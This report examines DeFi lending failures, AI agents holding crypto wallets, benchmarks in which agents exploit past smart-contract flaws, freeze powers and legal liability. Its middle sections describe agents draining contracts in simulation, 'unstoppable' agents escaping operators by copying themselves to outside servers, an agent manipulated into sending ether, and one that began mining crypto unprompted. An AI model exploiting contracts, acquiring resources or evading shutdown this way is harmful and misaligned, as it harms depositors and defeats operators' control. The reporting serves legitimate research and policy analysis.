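### A price that should have moved

Aave's contracts, oracles and liquidations all worked as designed, as its report stresses, but Aave's token holders had chosen to accept rsETH as collateral and to lend up to 93% of its value. Every loan against collateral depends on a judgment about what the collateral is worth, and the code applies that judgment to any borrower, including a thief.

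In the second bZx attack of 2020, the lender used a price that the borrower had just inflated, whereas the price of rsETH stayed the same when it should have fallen. Averaging prices over time would have stopped the bZx attacker but wouldn't have helped Aave, because the rsETH price had no sudden jump to smooth out.

A check on the backing would have been more useful. The public balance of the bridge's Ethereum contract fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223 in a single step. A rule that stopped new loans after such a drop could have taken effect before the attacker's first deposit. It would sometimes stop loans after a large but legitimate withdrawal, but that seems minor compared with a rescue of this size. Greenfield proposed a similar rule, under which borrowing limits fall automatically when a token's bridge or price source gets weaker.

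An attacker can also change the lender's assumptions directly. At the protocol Drift, attackers gained control of the governing keys, then carried out the theft using collateral and oracle settings they controlled. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) lists 135 incidents from the first half of the year, with total losses of $940 million. The two largest losses, $292 million at Kelp and $285 million at Drift, made up 61% of that total. The median loss was $413,000, so the $308,000 loss at MORE in November was more typical.

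Aave became stricter over the rest of the year. On 1 June it was reviewing every asset on its third version and changing hundreds of risk settings, according to Whale Alert's *Aave tightens V3 listing and collateral standards* (2026). In November its risk adviser LlamaRisk proposed freezing several tokens in the main market, including rsETH, osETH (another staked ether token) and two versions of bitcoin. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) counts $1.03 billion of debt against these tokens. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) gives a smaller total for three tokens, perhaps because it leaves out rsETH.

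In a forum post, someone signing as the founder of StakeWise, which issues osETH, asked for a separate vote on that token. On 9 November borrowers owed $256.6 million of WETH against $279.4 million of osETH. That was 92 cents of debt per dollar of collateral, almost the same ratio as the attacker's largest loan in April.

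## What AI agents have done with on-chain money

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools. It can borrow from the contracts described above as easily as a person can. Agents have held crypto wallets since at least 2024, and researchers have so far found them making a great many tiny payments, doing some trading and borrowing very little. In simulations, though, agents have worked out how to empty contracts that once held millions of dollars.

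### Wallets, approval and the off switch

People who call an agent autonomous may mean that it has a wallet, trades without asking anyone, or can't be switched off. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the academic research group IC3, warn against confusing these meanings. Software has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and "execution autonomy" if nobody can tamper with it, censor it or shut it down.

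A simple contract that nobody can change or pause has execution autonomy but no intelligence. A language model running on a rented server can devise a trading strategy, but it lacks execution autonomy because the operator can turn off the server. Giving that model a wallet lets it pay and trade without a person approving each transaction. Allen and colleagues call this automation, and it does not make the model more autonomous. They add that ordinary financial services can also offer it, and some already do.

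*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies AI agents by what they are allowed to do. Assistive agents only analyse and recommend, semi-autonomous agents carry out transactions within set permissions, and fully autonomous agents plan and act independently. Most of the DeFi trading agents it covers are semi-autonomous. It found hardly any projects for agents that pay their running costs from income they earn on a blockchain.

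Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone could build one on purpose, or an agent built for another job could escape its operator's control and copy itself elsewhere. A wallet would help it survive, but it would also need computers to run on. The survey cites tests in which models managed many of the steps of copying themselves to outside servers but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks gave them particular trouble. The newest models may do better, but this obstacle matters because hosting companies can require identification, which lending contracts do not.

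### Accounts for agents

Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange, has offered developers tools for giving agents wallets since 2024. In June 2026 it opened a service for ordinary customers, described in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026). A customer connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to an existing Coinbase account and sets a spending limit. The agent can then trade crypto and derivatives from either a separate portfolio or the main balance. The customer can ask for a single recommendation, order one trade a day for a week, or give the agent an investment idea and let it run the strategy alone.

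An agent running a strategy alone trades without anyone approving each step, but it can still be stopped. Coinbase advertises that agents operate "within limits you control", and the exchange has identified the customer who owns the account.

### Payments of a few cents

Agents on Coinbase can also pay for data and computing through x402, a payment standard that Coinbase created. A website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin payment. A company called a facilitator then records the payment on the blockchain and pays the gas fee.

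The totals look impressive. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They then traced where the money went:

- In 21% of the payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated in a closed group of wallets. Ling and colleagues call these fictitious.
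- Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, for example wallets with the same unusual source of funds. Some of these may be a payment company's internal bookkeeping instead of deliberate fakery.
- The remaining 15% went to a recipient outside any cluster that they could link to the payer.

The fictitious payments made up 54% of the value, so at most $20.3 million could be real commerce. Ling and colleagues could match only $187,861 to services listed in the standard's main catalogue. The true figure is between the two, and the lower one is probably much too low, since most recipients do not appear in the catalogue. The number of payments is nearly worthless as a measure of adoption. Facilitators cover the gas, so anyone can produce payments almost for free, and gas for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000.

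The catalogue itself is mostly duplicates. Its 25,163 listings on Base lead to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 30 days of x402 on Base in the summer of 2026. In that time, 16,892 buyers made 11.6 million payments worth $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents per payment and $38 per buyer. The daily value was about a seventh of that in Ling's data, though Jin and colleagues tracked fewer facilitators. These figures include any payments people made to themselves, and simple scripts can also use x402, so spending by AI agents must be lower.

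### Trading agents and their investors

In late 2024 many projects began selling tokens linked to AI agents that were supposed to invest in DeFi. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started from more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI, of which 1,035 offered some kind of DeFi trading or investment. It then examined ten large projects of different types more closely. Only three actively traded with pooled money. Two put funds into passive strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

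Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, so anyone could see their transactions, but Yu and colleagues still could not tell whether software had decided on a trade or a person had signed it by hand. In interviews, the team behind ElizaOS, a popular framework for building such agents, told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team at Virtuals, a platform where people had launched over 17,000 agents, said that most used basic connections to other services and few could execute trades in an advanced way.

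This evidence comes mainly from 2024 and 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The ten projects are also not a random sample. Better evidence has been slow to appear. In October 2026, *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* still called the study the most systematic audit of its kind, and noted that traders had very little information for judging whether an agent follows its own rules.

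The projects did show that an agent can obtain capital without a loan. A team launches a token, buyers pay for it, and some of the money goes into a treasury that the agent is supposed to manage. Nobody has to repay this money, so it counts as net capital. The largest project, ai16z, had a treasury worth $23 million at its peak in early 2025, while its token had a market value of $2.7 billion. The $23 million overstates the spendable amount, because the treasury's largest holdings were small tokens, including ai16z's own. Only two of the other nine treasuries in Yu and colleagues' table ever exceeded $1 million.

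By the end of February 2026, eleven treasuries were ahead by $34.3 million in total, but the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were down by a combined $191.7 million. Among the wallets that made money, the top 1% took 81% of the gains. These estimates are based on daily balances and count gifts of tokens as purchases. They still suggest that funding an agent this way would require a steady supply of new buyers unaware of the earlier losses.

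### Agents that borrow

Jin and colleagues also looked at what agents' wallets do apart from x402. They sampled agents from the ERC-8004 registry that advertise tools for other AI systems to use, and traced them to 605 wallets on three blockchains. Between January and the start of August 2026, 445 of these wallets sent 87,359 successful transactions:

| Type of transaction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
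| Token transfers | 20,351 | 23.3% |
| Trades on decentralized exchanges | 13,079 | 15.0% |
| Permissions for contracts to move tokens | 8,146 | 9.3% |
| Calls to lending protocols | 373 | 0.4% |
| Could not be classified | 45,410 | 52.0% |

The lending category counts borrowing and deposits together, so the number of loans among its 373 calls is unknown, as are the amounts. Some of the unclassified transactions may also involve lending. If they contained the same mix as the rest, lending would still be under 1% of the total. Some of the wallets belong to the agents' owners, who may have sent transactions themselves.

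AI agents already have tools for borrowing. Aave has a page for agents that covers repaying a loan, switching it to another asset and building a leveraged position. The user sees the resulting health factor before signing, so a person still approves the transaction. MetaMask, which makes a widely used crypto wallet, tells developers to have the agent confirm the amount and the effect on the health factor before it borrows from Aave. In the wallet's guarded mode, Aave's contracts must be on an approved list, and a transaction with an untrusted contract requires a second form of authentication.

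In the examples that report amounts, the loans are tiny. A hackathon project listed by Chainlink let an agent pay bills by borrowing USDC from Aave against deposited collateral. The project took out six real loans on Base. Its contract allowed at most $100 per loan and $200 per day, so the six loans totaled no more than $600. The contract also required a health factor of at least 1.6 after each loan. With a liquidation threshold of 80%, this required at least $200 of collateral for every $100 borrowed. The contract paid the approved recipient directly, and even the wallet's owner could not trigger a loan without a signed report from Chainlink's network.

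ETHGlobal's *BorrowBot* (2026) describes a more ambitious hackathon project. The user supplies all the collateral in ether or bitcoin tokens, and an agent borrows USDC against it on Morpho. The agent invests the USDC and watches the position around the clock to avoid liquidation.

These cases do not prove that larger loans to agents are rare. Because addresses are pseudonymous, an agent with a million dollars of ether could have borrowed against it without anyone noticing. The arbitrage programs that take flash loans are also software, but as far as anyone has shown, they mostly follow fixed rules.

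### Past attacks as an exam

Researchers know much more about how well agents can attack contracts, because they can test that on a private copy of a blockchain. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programs connected to the AI company Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base. It excludes attacks that relied on stolen keys or tricking people.

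For each contract, an agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it. The agent passed if it gained at least 0.1 units of the network's own currency. Ten models each got eight attempts, and together they succeeded on just over half the contracts.

Models may have read about old attacks during training, so Xiao and colleagues counted separately the attacks that had happened after the models' training data ended. They also searched for unknown flaws in 2,849 recent contracts on BNB's chain:

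| Contracts | Number | Exploited in simulation | Simulated proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past cases | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Past cases from after the training data | 34 | 19 | up to $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The success rate was no lower on the newer cases, so memory alone can't explain the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 13 of the 20 cases that were new to it.

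Xiao and colleagues also report that simulated proceeds from the 2025 cases doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. That figure is less reliable because two of the cases account for 92% of the money. Opus 4.5 made $3.5 million from one of them, nearly all of its proceeds from the newer cases, while GPT-5 made $1.12 million from the same flaw. A model's total therefore depends heavily on how it does on a couple of contracts.

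### A profit of $218

Of these tests, the search for new flaws came closest to measuring a profit. Running GPT-5 once on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The two flaws it found were worth $3,694, which leaves a profit of $218. Missing either flaw would have meant a loss of at least several hundred dollars.

A real attacker would also have faced competition. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the funds exposed by the first flaw, an anonymous researcher recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. Anyone watching the queue of pending transactions might also have copied the agent's attack before it went through.

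The costs are falling, though. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about two thirds over four generations of Claude. If the cost of searching the contracts had fallen at the same rate, the search would have cost under $1,200 and made about $2,500. But most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and those searches may not get cheaper as quickly. Choosing contracts better could also save money.

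Each test started with 1,000,000 units of the network's currency, so the tests did not measure whether an agent could raise the money for an attack. On Ethereum, that was about $2.3 billion at April 2026 prices, more than the largest Aave flash loan that Saggers and colleagues found. A flash loan can often supply the money for an attack that fits into one transaction, so the starting balance matters mainly for attacks that require holding assets for hours or days. Neither of the two new flaws seems to have required much capital to exploit.

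### Price manipulation and missing leverage

The attacks on bZx and Cream needed several trades and loans in the right order. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason of a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in the industry, tested whether an agent could work out such a sequence. They ran the test in the spring of 2026 on 20 past cases of price manipulation on Ethereum, using a standard coding tool running GPT 5.4 as the agent. In each case, the agent was given the contract's address and told to look for a price manipulation flaw. A profit of $100 counted as success.

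In a first run the agent solved 10 of the 20 cases, but it had looked up the real attacks. After Park and Gleason cut off that information, it solved two. When they then gave it structured guidance drawn from an analysis of the same 20 incidents, it solved 14.

The rise from 10% to 70% shows how much expert knowledge can help, but not how well the agent would do on a protocol nobody has attacked yet. Park and Gleason deliberately based the guidance on the test cases to find the upper limit. They were more struck by the six remaining failures. The agent identified the underlying flaw in every case, but in those six it could not turn the flaw into a profitable attack.

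Leveraged borrowing was one of the agent's weak points. In one case, the real attacker had borrowed repeatedly to build a much larger position and take money from several markets. The agent assessed each market separately and concluded that the attack would lose money. In other cases, it found a workable approach but rejected it because it underestimated the profit. The agent also struggled to find the sequence of trades and to choose their sizes, although Qin and colleagues' program could already choose sizes in 2020.

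The two tests measured different things, which helps explain the gap between the 10% and SCONE-bench's 51%. In SCONE-bench, a case counted as solved if any of ten models solved it in any of eight attempts. The benchmark also covered all kinds of coding errors, and price manipulation is among the harder kinds.

### Newer models

Models have improved since both tests, so the scores are best read as a minimum for late 2026. Park and Gleason had hoped to repeat their test with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced shortly after they finished. Allen and colleagues report that Mythos can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws by itself, but this does not show whether it can plan a series of leveraged loans.

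Allen and colleagues also compare two other benchmarks, BountyBench and EVMBench, which test whether agents can find, fix and exploit flaws. Agents were better at fixing flaws than exploiting them in BountyBench, but the reverse was true in EVMBench, where later models did better at all three tasks. Allen and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

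Defenders have one advantage in these tests because they can run an agent on a contract before it holds any money, and at $1.22 per contract the cost is trivial. But an agent's failure to find flaws doesn't prove a contract safe, just as human audits didn't prove Balancer safe.

### Did AI carry out the attacks of 2026?

Xiao and colleagues write that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 by themselves. That share comes from simulated attacks on the 34 newer cases in their benchmark, none of which involved stolen keys or deception. The proceeds from those simulated attacks were at most $4.6 million, less than 1% of the $680 million that Immunefi counts as lost in 2025. The two totals cover different sets of incidents, but most of the money was lost in attacks that the agents did not reproduce.

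The same problem arises with the largest losses of 2026. The Drift attack depended on control of the governing keys, which SCONE-bench does not test. The Kelp theft has been linked to North Korea, but the hackers may have used AI to find the weakness, to write some of the code, or not at all.

A public ledger doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the code for an attack, because the transactions look the same either way. Unusual speed or complexity is weak evidence of a model, since people were writing automated attacks long before language models could. Records from the attackers' computers, or from the company that ran the model, would be much better evidence.

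Allen and colleagues suggest comparing advances in AI with the number and size of attacks over time. This could show a trend, but not who was behind any particular attack. The number of incidents would be a better guide than the money lost, because the Kelp and Drift attacks dominate the total for the first half of the year. Even a sharp rise in incidents could have causes other than AI, such as more money in DeFi or a batch of badly written new protocols.

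### Does crypto make AI more dangerous?

Marino and Juels (2025) see the difficulty of telling agents from people as one of the dangers of giving agents crypto. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, they argue that such access creates kinds of harm that do not arise when agents use ordinary money, and name three: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

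In one hypothetical example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. No bank handles the payments, so nobody can block them. The contract keeps accepting money after people have recognised the fraud, because its code can't be changed. The agent's address does not reveal who runs it. Smart contracts can also guarantee payment between people who don't trust each other, so the agent could hire people to help.

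Marino and Juels also mention three real incidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker manipulated another agent, AIXBT, into sending $100,000 of ether. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent under development had started mining cryptocurrency without instructions.

The first two cases show why irreversible payments are risky for a system that makes mistakes. A bank can often undo a transfer to the wrong person. But the agents lost their own funds, and nothing suggests that their operators were unable to turn them off. The Alibaba case is more worrying because the agent was acquiring resources on its own initiative, but the researchers noticed and, as in the other two cases, the agent could be stopped.

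The most serious objection comes from Allen and colleagues' distinction. Juels, who is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, co-edited that survey, so the two works are not entirely at odds. If a wallet only automates payments, the operator of a fraudulent agent can still shut it down, and a court can hold the operator responsible. Human fraudsters already run pyramid schemes through smart contracts under false names. An agent might run them faster or more often, which would increase an existing kind of harm without creating a new one.

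The claim is stronger for an agent that also has execution autonomy. Marino and Juels describe a partnership that lets developers run agents on a decentralized network of computers whose hardware is designed to stop their owners from inspecting or altering the program. If such an agent kept running after its operator disappeared, there might be nobody to arrest and no single server to turn off, which does seem new. The agent would still have to pay for its computing, so it would need income or capital of its own.

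Marino and Juels go further and say that access to crypto should itself count as a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that suggests an AI system could cause great harm. This seems too broad. Accounts are free, so whether a model can set up a wallet is a poor measure of the harm it could do. A better test would be whether the model can get money into the wallet and keep it there. An agent that earns a few cents per request can do far less harm than one that can drain a lending pool.

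Another objection is that crypto is easier to control than the argument implies. Exchanges identify their customers, and issuers of some stablecoins can freeze the coins. Marino and Juels acknowledge both controls but doubt that they are enough.

Their proposals include testing agents' blockchain skills before release, adapting fraud detection to look for agents, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents deploy. Allen and colleagues favor limits that apply before any harm occurs, such as spending caps, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage. The hackathon project's $100 cap is a small example. Such limits work well for an owner who worries about an agent's mistakes, but they would do little against someone who wants an unstoppable agent, since that person would leave them out.

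## Who can still freeze, pause or refuse

A lending contract doesn't check who is borrowing, but borrowers still depend on people who can intervene. A company issues the stablecoins, operators run the blockchain, and if the borrower is software, it usually runs on a server rented from someone else.

| Who can intervene | What they can do | Where the power comes from | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
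| Stablecoin issuer | block an address | the token's code, the issuer's terms, court orders | ether, bitcoin and other issuers' tokens |
| Protocol guardian | stop new loans or close a market | the protocol's code and its token holders | tokens that have already left |
| Blockchain operators | halt the network or move assets on it | control of the network's software | assets on other blockchains |
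| Exchange | refuse a customer or hold a deposit | identity laws and the customer's contract | tokens that never arrive there |
| Hosting company | shut down the server | the customer's contract | the agent's wallet and open loans |

Most of these powers are used only after somebody notices a problem. An agent that borrows against its own ether and repays on time gives nobody a reason to use them, so the evidence on how well they work comes from thefts.

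### Stablecoin issuers

USDT and USDC, the two largest dollar stablecoins, have blocklists in their contracts. Once the issuer lists an address, that address can no longer send the tokens it holds.

The largest test so far came on 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that a researcher alerted Tether, the issuer of USDT, at 4:38pm New York time, about half an hour after the theft began. Tether and Circle, the issuer of USDC, began freezing tokens less than 30 minutes later, and by about 5:25pm they had announced freezes of more than $2.3 billion. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) gives a figure of $1.8 billion for the first 40 minutes after the main sweep, so the announced total probably includes later freezes.

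A court order could hardly have arrived that fast, so the issuers must have relied on their own terms. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. TRM Labs estimates in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) that the Binance attacker still held about $2.4 billion, which Novaknown lists as more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 BTC. White reports in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* that issuers froze only $318,000 of the $387.5 million stolen from that exchange, less than 0.1%, because most of the money was in cryptocurrencies that no company controls.

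An issuer can block borrowed stablecoins as long as the borrower keeps them in that form, but the Kelp attacker borrowed ether.

### Guardians and validators

Many protocols let a small group, often called guardians, stop activity in an emergency. Typus, a protocol on the Sui blockchain, paused all its contracts 15 minutes after it detected an attack in October 2025, according to Nominis, a blockchain security firm. It still lost $3.44 million because its monitoring didn't detect the attack in real time. Aave took about 85 minutes to begin freezing its rsETH markets in April 2026. Guardians can't interrupt a flash loan attack, but they can prevent a repeat.

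A full pause can also hurt honest borrowers. They can't repay or add collateral while prices move, and some may face liquidation as soon as the market reopens. Aave therefore distinguishes a freeze, which blocks new deposits and loans, from a pause, which also blocks repayments, withdrawals and liquidations. Morpho's core contract has no pause function, so its lenders have to protect themselves by withdrawing.

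The operators of some blockchains can go further. Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve elected members, nine of whom must agree to an emergency action. On 30 October, the day after the Binance theft, the council took 8,425 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB, the network's own token, from an attacker's address. It did so without the private key, by temporarily changing the network's software, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). At the prices on that page, the assets were worth about $31 million, roughly 1% of everything frozen after the theft.

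Validators of Cosmos Hub, a network linked to Neutron, stopped the network for about 24 hours during the Neutron attack, which locked out all its users. White reports that the validators moved 1.73 million ATOM, the network's token, out of the attacker's wallet, but $1.8 million had already left for Ethereum. After the Cetus theft of May 2025, Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the attacker's addresses. This froze about $162 million of the $223 million stolen, and a vote later approved returning it.

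Ethereum has no council of this kind. Its community changed the ledger once, in 2016, to undo the theft of 3.6 million ETH from an investment fund called The DAO. That took about a month, and the people who objected kept the original ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

### Exchanges and hosting companies

Borrowers usually need an exchange to turn crypto into bank money. US exchanges must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In the European Union, when a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet outside the exchange, the exchange must also check whether the customer controls that wallet. These checks can help investigators identify the customer. Blockaid's *How a Single LayerZero DVN Compromise Drained $292M from KelpDAO* traced some of the money in the Kelp case through deposit addresses at Binance.

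Identity checks don't stop people who break in. Binance identifies its customers, but the attackers got in through an employee's computer and the company's internal AI tool, according to Chowdhary. Binance reports that its investigation does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft by itself.

An agent that pays its bills in stablecoins may not need an exchange, but the company that rents it a server can close its account. The company that supplies its language model can also cut it off, unless the agent runs on a model anyone can download. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly hosts shut down a misbehaving financial agent.

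Turning off the server leaves the agent's loans open with nobody there to repay them or add collateral, so a highly leveraged position may soon be liquidated. Until then, anyone else who has the private key can take over the wallet.

### How much stolen money comes back

Blockaid, a security company, surveyed 60 attacks from January to August 2026 that caused $1.18 billion in losses. By 2 September, victims had recovered $9.8 million and another $81.4 million was frozen, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*. Only five of the 60 attacks led to any freeze or recovery.

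Protocols, governance bodies and validators secured $90.4 million of the $91.2 million, so stablecoin issuers, exchanges and police together secured at most $0.8 million. Most of the frozen money is probably the ether that Arbitrum's council froze after the Kelp theft, worth about $71 million at the time.

Speed explains part of this. In the 59 attacks with usable data, attackers first moved the money after a median of 17 minutes, and in 13 of them it took less than a minute. Even the fast response at Binance would have come after the first transfer in most of these cases. The kind of asset also matters. Blockaid could identify the addresses holding another $287.1 million but found no mechanism for freezing it, and about $229 million of that came from the Drift attack.

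The 60 attacks are a selection. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid verified 212 exploits in the first six months alone, with losses of over $1.1 billion. The 60 therefore seem to account for most of the money lost but leave out many small cases, where recovery rates may differ. Blockaid also sells protection against attacks, so it benefits from showing how rarely victims recover their money.

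Other records look very different:

| Theft or sample | Taken | Frozen or returned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockaid's 60 attacks, 2026 | $1.18 billion | $91.2 million | 8% |
| Major incidents of 2025 | $2.94 billion | about $380 million | 13% |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | 45% |
| Bitget | $387.5 million | $318,000 | 0.1% |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | about $162 million | 73% |
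| Near Intents | $3.8 million | $3.8 million | 100% |

Asianet Newsable attributes the 2025 share to the security firm SlowMist. Binance's own figures are close to the 44% of $6.43 billion that the tracing firm Elliptic calculated, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

Adding just one case, Binance, to Blockaid's sample would raise the share frozen or returned from 8% to 39%. But frozen money may take months to reach its owners, if it ever does. In late November Binance still hadn't confirmed how much it had received back, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Victims can also be compensated without any recovery, as when the DeFi United fund restored the backing of rsETH.

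Near Intents, a service for swapping tokens between blockchains, persuaded its attacker to return everything. White's *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* reports that the service told the attacker "We have identified you, sir" and received the money the next day with an apology. The attacker behind the Euler theft also returned the money, after weeks of pressure. This approach depends on a person who fears arrest, so it would work against an autonomous agent only if somebody could find the operator.

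### Must a lending protocol identify its users?

Legal duties apply to people and companies, not to code. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires money transmitters and some other financial businesses to identify customers. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, said in 2019 guidance that creating a decentralized application does not by itself make someone a money transmitter, but that the owners or operators of an application that accepts and transmits money can be.

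bZx provides an example of how regulators have applied the rules. After the attacks of 2020, its founders handed control to token holders, who renamed it Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued in 2022 over its margin trading. One charge was that it had no program for identifying customers. In June 2023 a federal court held that the DAO could be sued as a "person" and fined it $643,542. But this was a default judgment, because nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the court never heard the arguments on the other side.

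Prosecutors have also gone after developers. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on money laundering and sanctions charges. Later that month a senior Justice Department official said prosecutors would not approve new charges of this kind where software is truly decentralized and only automates transactions between users, without anyone else controlling the assets, though the department can change this policy.

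Congress has moved towards imposing fewer duties on DeFi. In April 2025 it repealed a tax rule that would have made some DeFi websites collect users' names and report their trades. The CLARITY Act, as the House passed it in July 2025, would exempt people who only write code or run an interface from much of securities and commodities regulation. Regulators would keep their powers against fraud and manipulation.

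In the EU, the main crypto law is the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), whose last transition period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. Exchanges and similar firms need authorisation and must identify customers. MiCA's preamble excludes fully decentralized services that have no intermediary, but does not define "fully". According to the preamble, the regulation also does not address crypto lending. If it did, Aave would be hard to classify, because anyone can call its contracts, but token holders set the limits and guardians can freeze markets. From 10 July 2027, a separate EU regulation will ban exchanges and other crypto service providers from keeping anonymous accounts.

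The law clearly covers exchanges but may not cover websites. Neither FinCEN's guidance nor MiCA requires borrowers to prove their identity to a lending contract that nobody operates.

### Mango Markets and the "code is law" defence

A US court had to consider whether taking a loan with no intention of repaying it is fraud if the protocol's code permits the loan. The case arose from Avraham Eisenberg's trades on Mango Markets, an exchange and lender on the Solana blockchain.

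In October 2022 Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango and had them take opposite sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, Mango's governance token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges Mango used to price it, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. The account that had bet on a rise now showed a large paper profit, and he borrowed about $110 million against it. When the price fell back, the collateral was worth far less than the debt. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved, and publicly described the trades as legal and as a "highly profitable trading strategy".

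A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions, for two reasons. He vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, since Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the links to New York were too weak. That ruling did not decide whether the manipulation was legal.

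The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made a false statement to Mango. Prosecutors argued that he had misrepresented the value of his collateral and that "borrowing" implied a promise to repay. But Mango had no terms of use forbidding what he did, and its software let anyone withdraw assets up to a limit calculated from current prices.

Defenders of such trades say that depositors chose a system whose only rules are in the code, and that courts shouldn't add others after somebody has lost money. Opponents reply that stock exchanges also execute a manipulator's orders automatically, and nobody takes this as permission to manipulate. Their argument seems stronger for price manipulation, since other traders and depositors rely on the price being genuine. It's weaker for wire fraud, which requires deception, because it isn't obvious whom Eisenberg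 deceived.

Juries can also find these cases difficult. In November 2025, one failed to reach a verdict on two brothers whom prosecutors accused of taking $25 million from Ethereum trading programs by exploiting how those programs submitted transactions.

A protocol could publish terms that forbid manipulation and require repayment, which might make a later prosecution easier. But someone who uses a program to call the contract directly may never see those terms.

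### Who answers for an agent's transactions?

Neither US nor EU law treats an AI agent as a legal person, so it can't be a defendant. Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Someone who gives an agent a wallet and tells it to borrow would have trouble disowning the loan.

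Criminal responsibility is harder to assign, because fraud requires intent. If an operator tells an agent to manipulate a price, the agent is a tool. If the operator only tells it to make money and it works out the Mango trades by itself, prosecutors would have to show what the operator knew or intended. The victims might still sue for negligence, for example, because the operator set no spending limit.

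The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain damage without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would do little for depositors whose pool an agent had emptied. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025, leaving claims outside the Product Liability Directive to national law.

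These rules work for an agent on Coinbase, which knows the customer behind each account. For an agent with an anonymous wallet, the law may assign responsibility to an operator whom nobody can find.

### Should there be more controls?

The main argument for more control is that it would protect depositors. If Aave had required identification, the Kelp attacker's new addresses could not have borrowed so quickly, and other depositors' ether might not have been stuck. Identity records would also help investigators trace an agent that causes harm back to its operator.

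Critics reply that the power to stop thieves can be used against anyone. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the wallets issuers targeted after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, raises a similar concern about Arbitrum's council. If nine people can move a thief's ether without the key, they can also move an honest user's, and a government could pressure them to do it.

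Identity checks also put customers' privacy at risk, because the records are valuable to criminals. In 2025 bribed support workers leaked data on almost 70,000 Coinbase customers, including home addresses and images of identity documents. The checks also exclude people without documents, about 800 million worldwide by the World Bank's estimate, though few of them are likely to have the crypto collateral these loans require.

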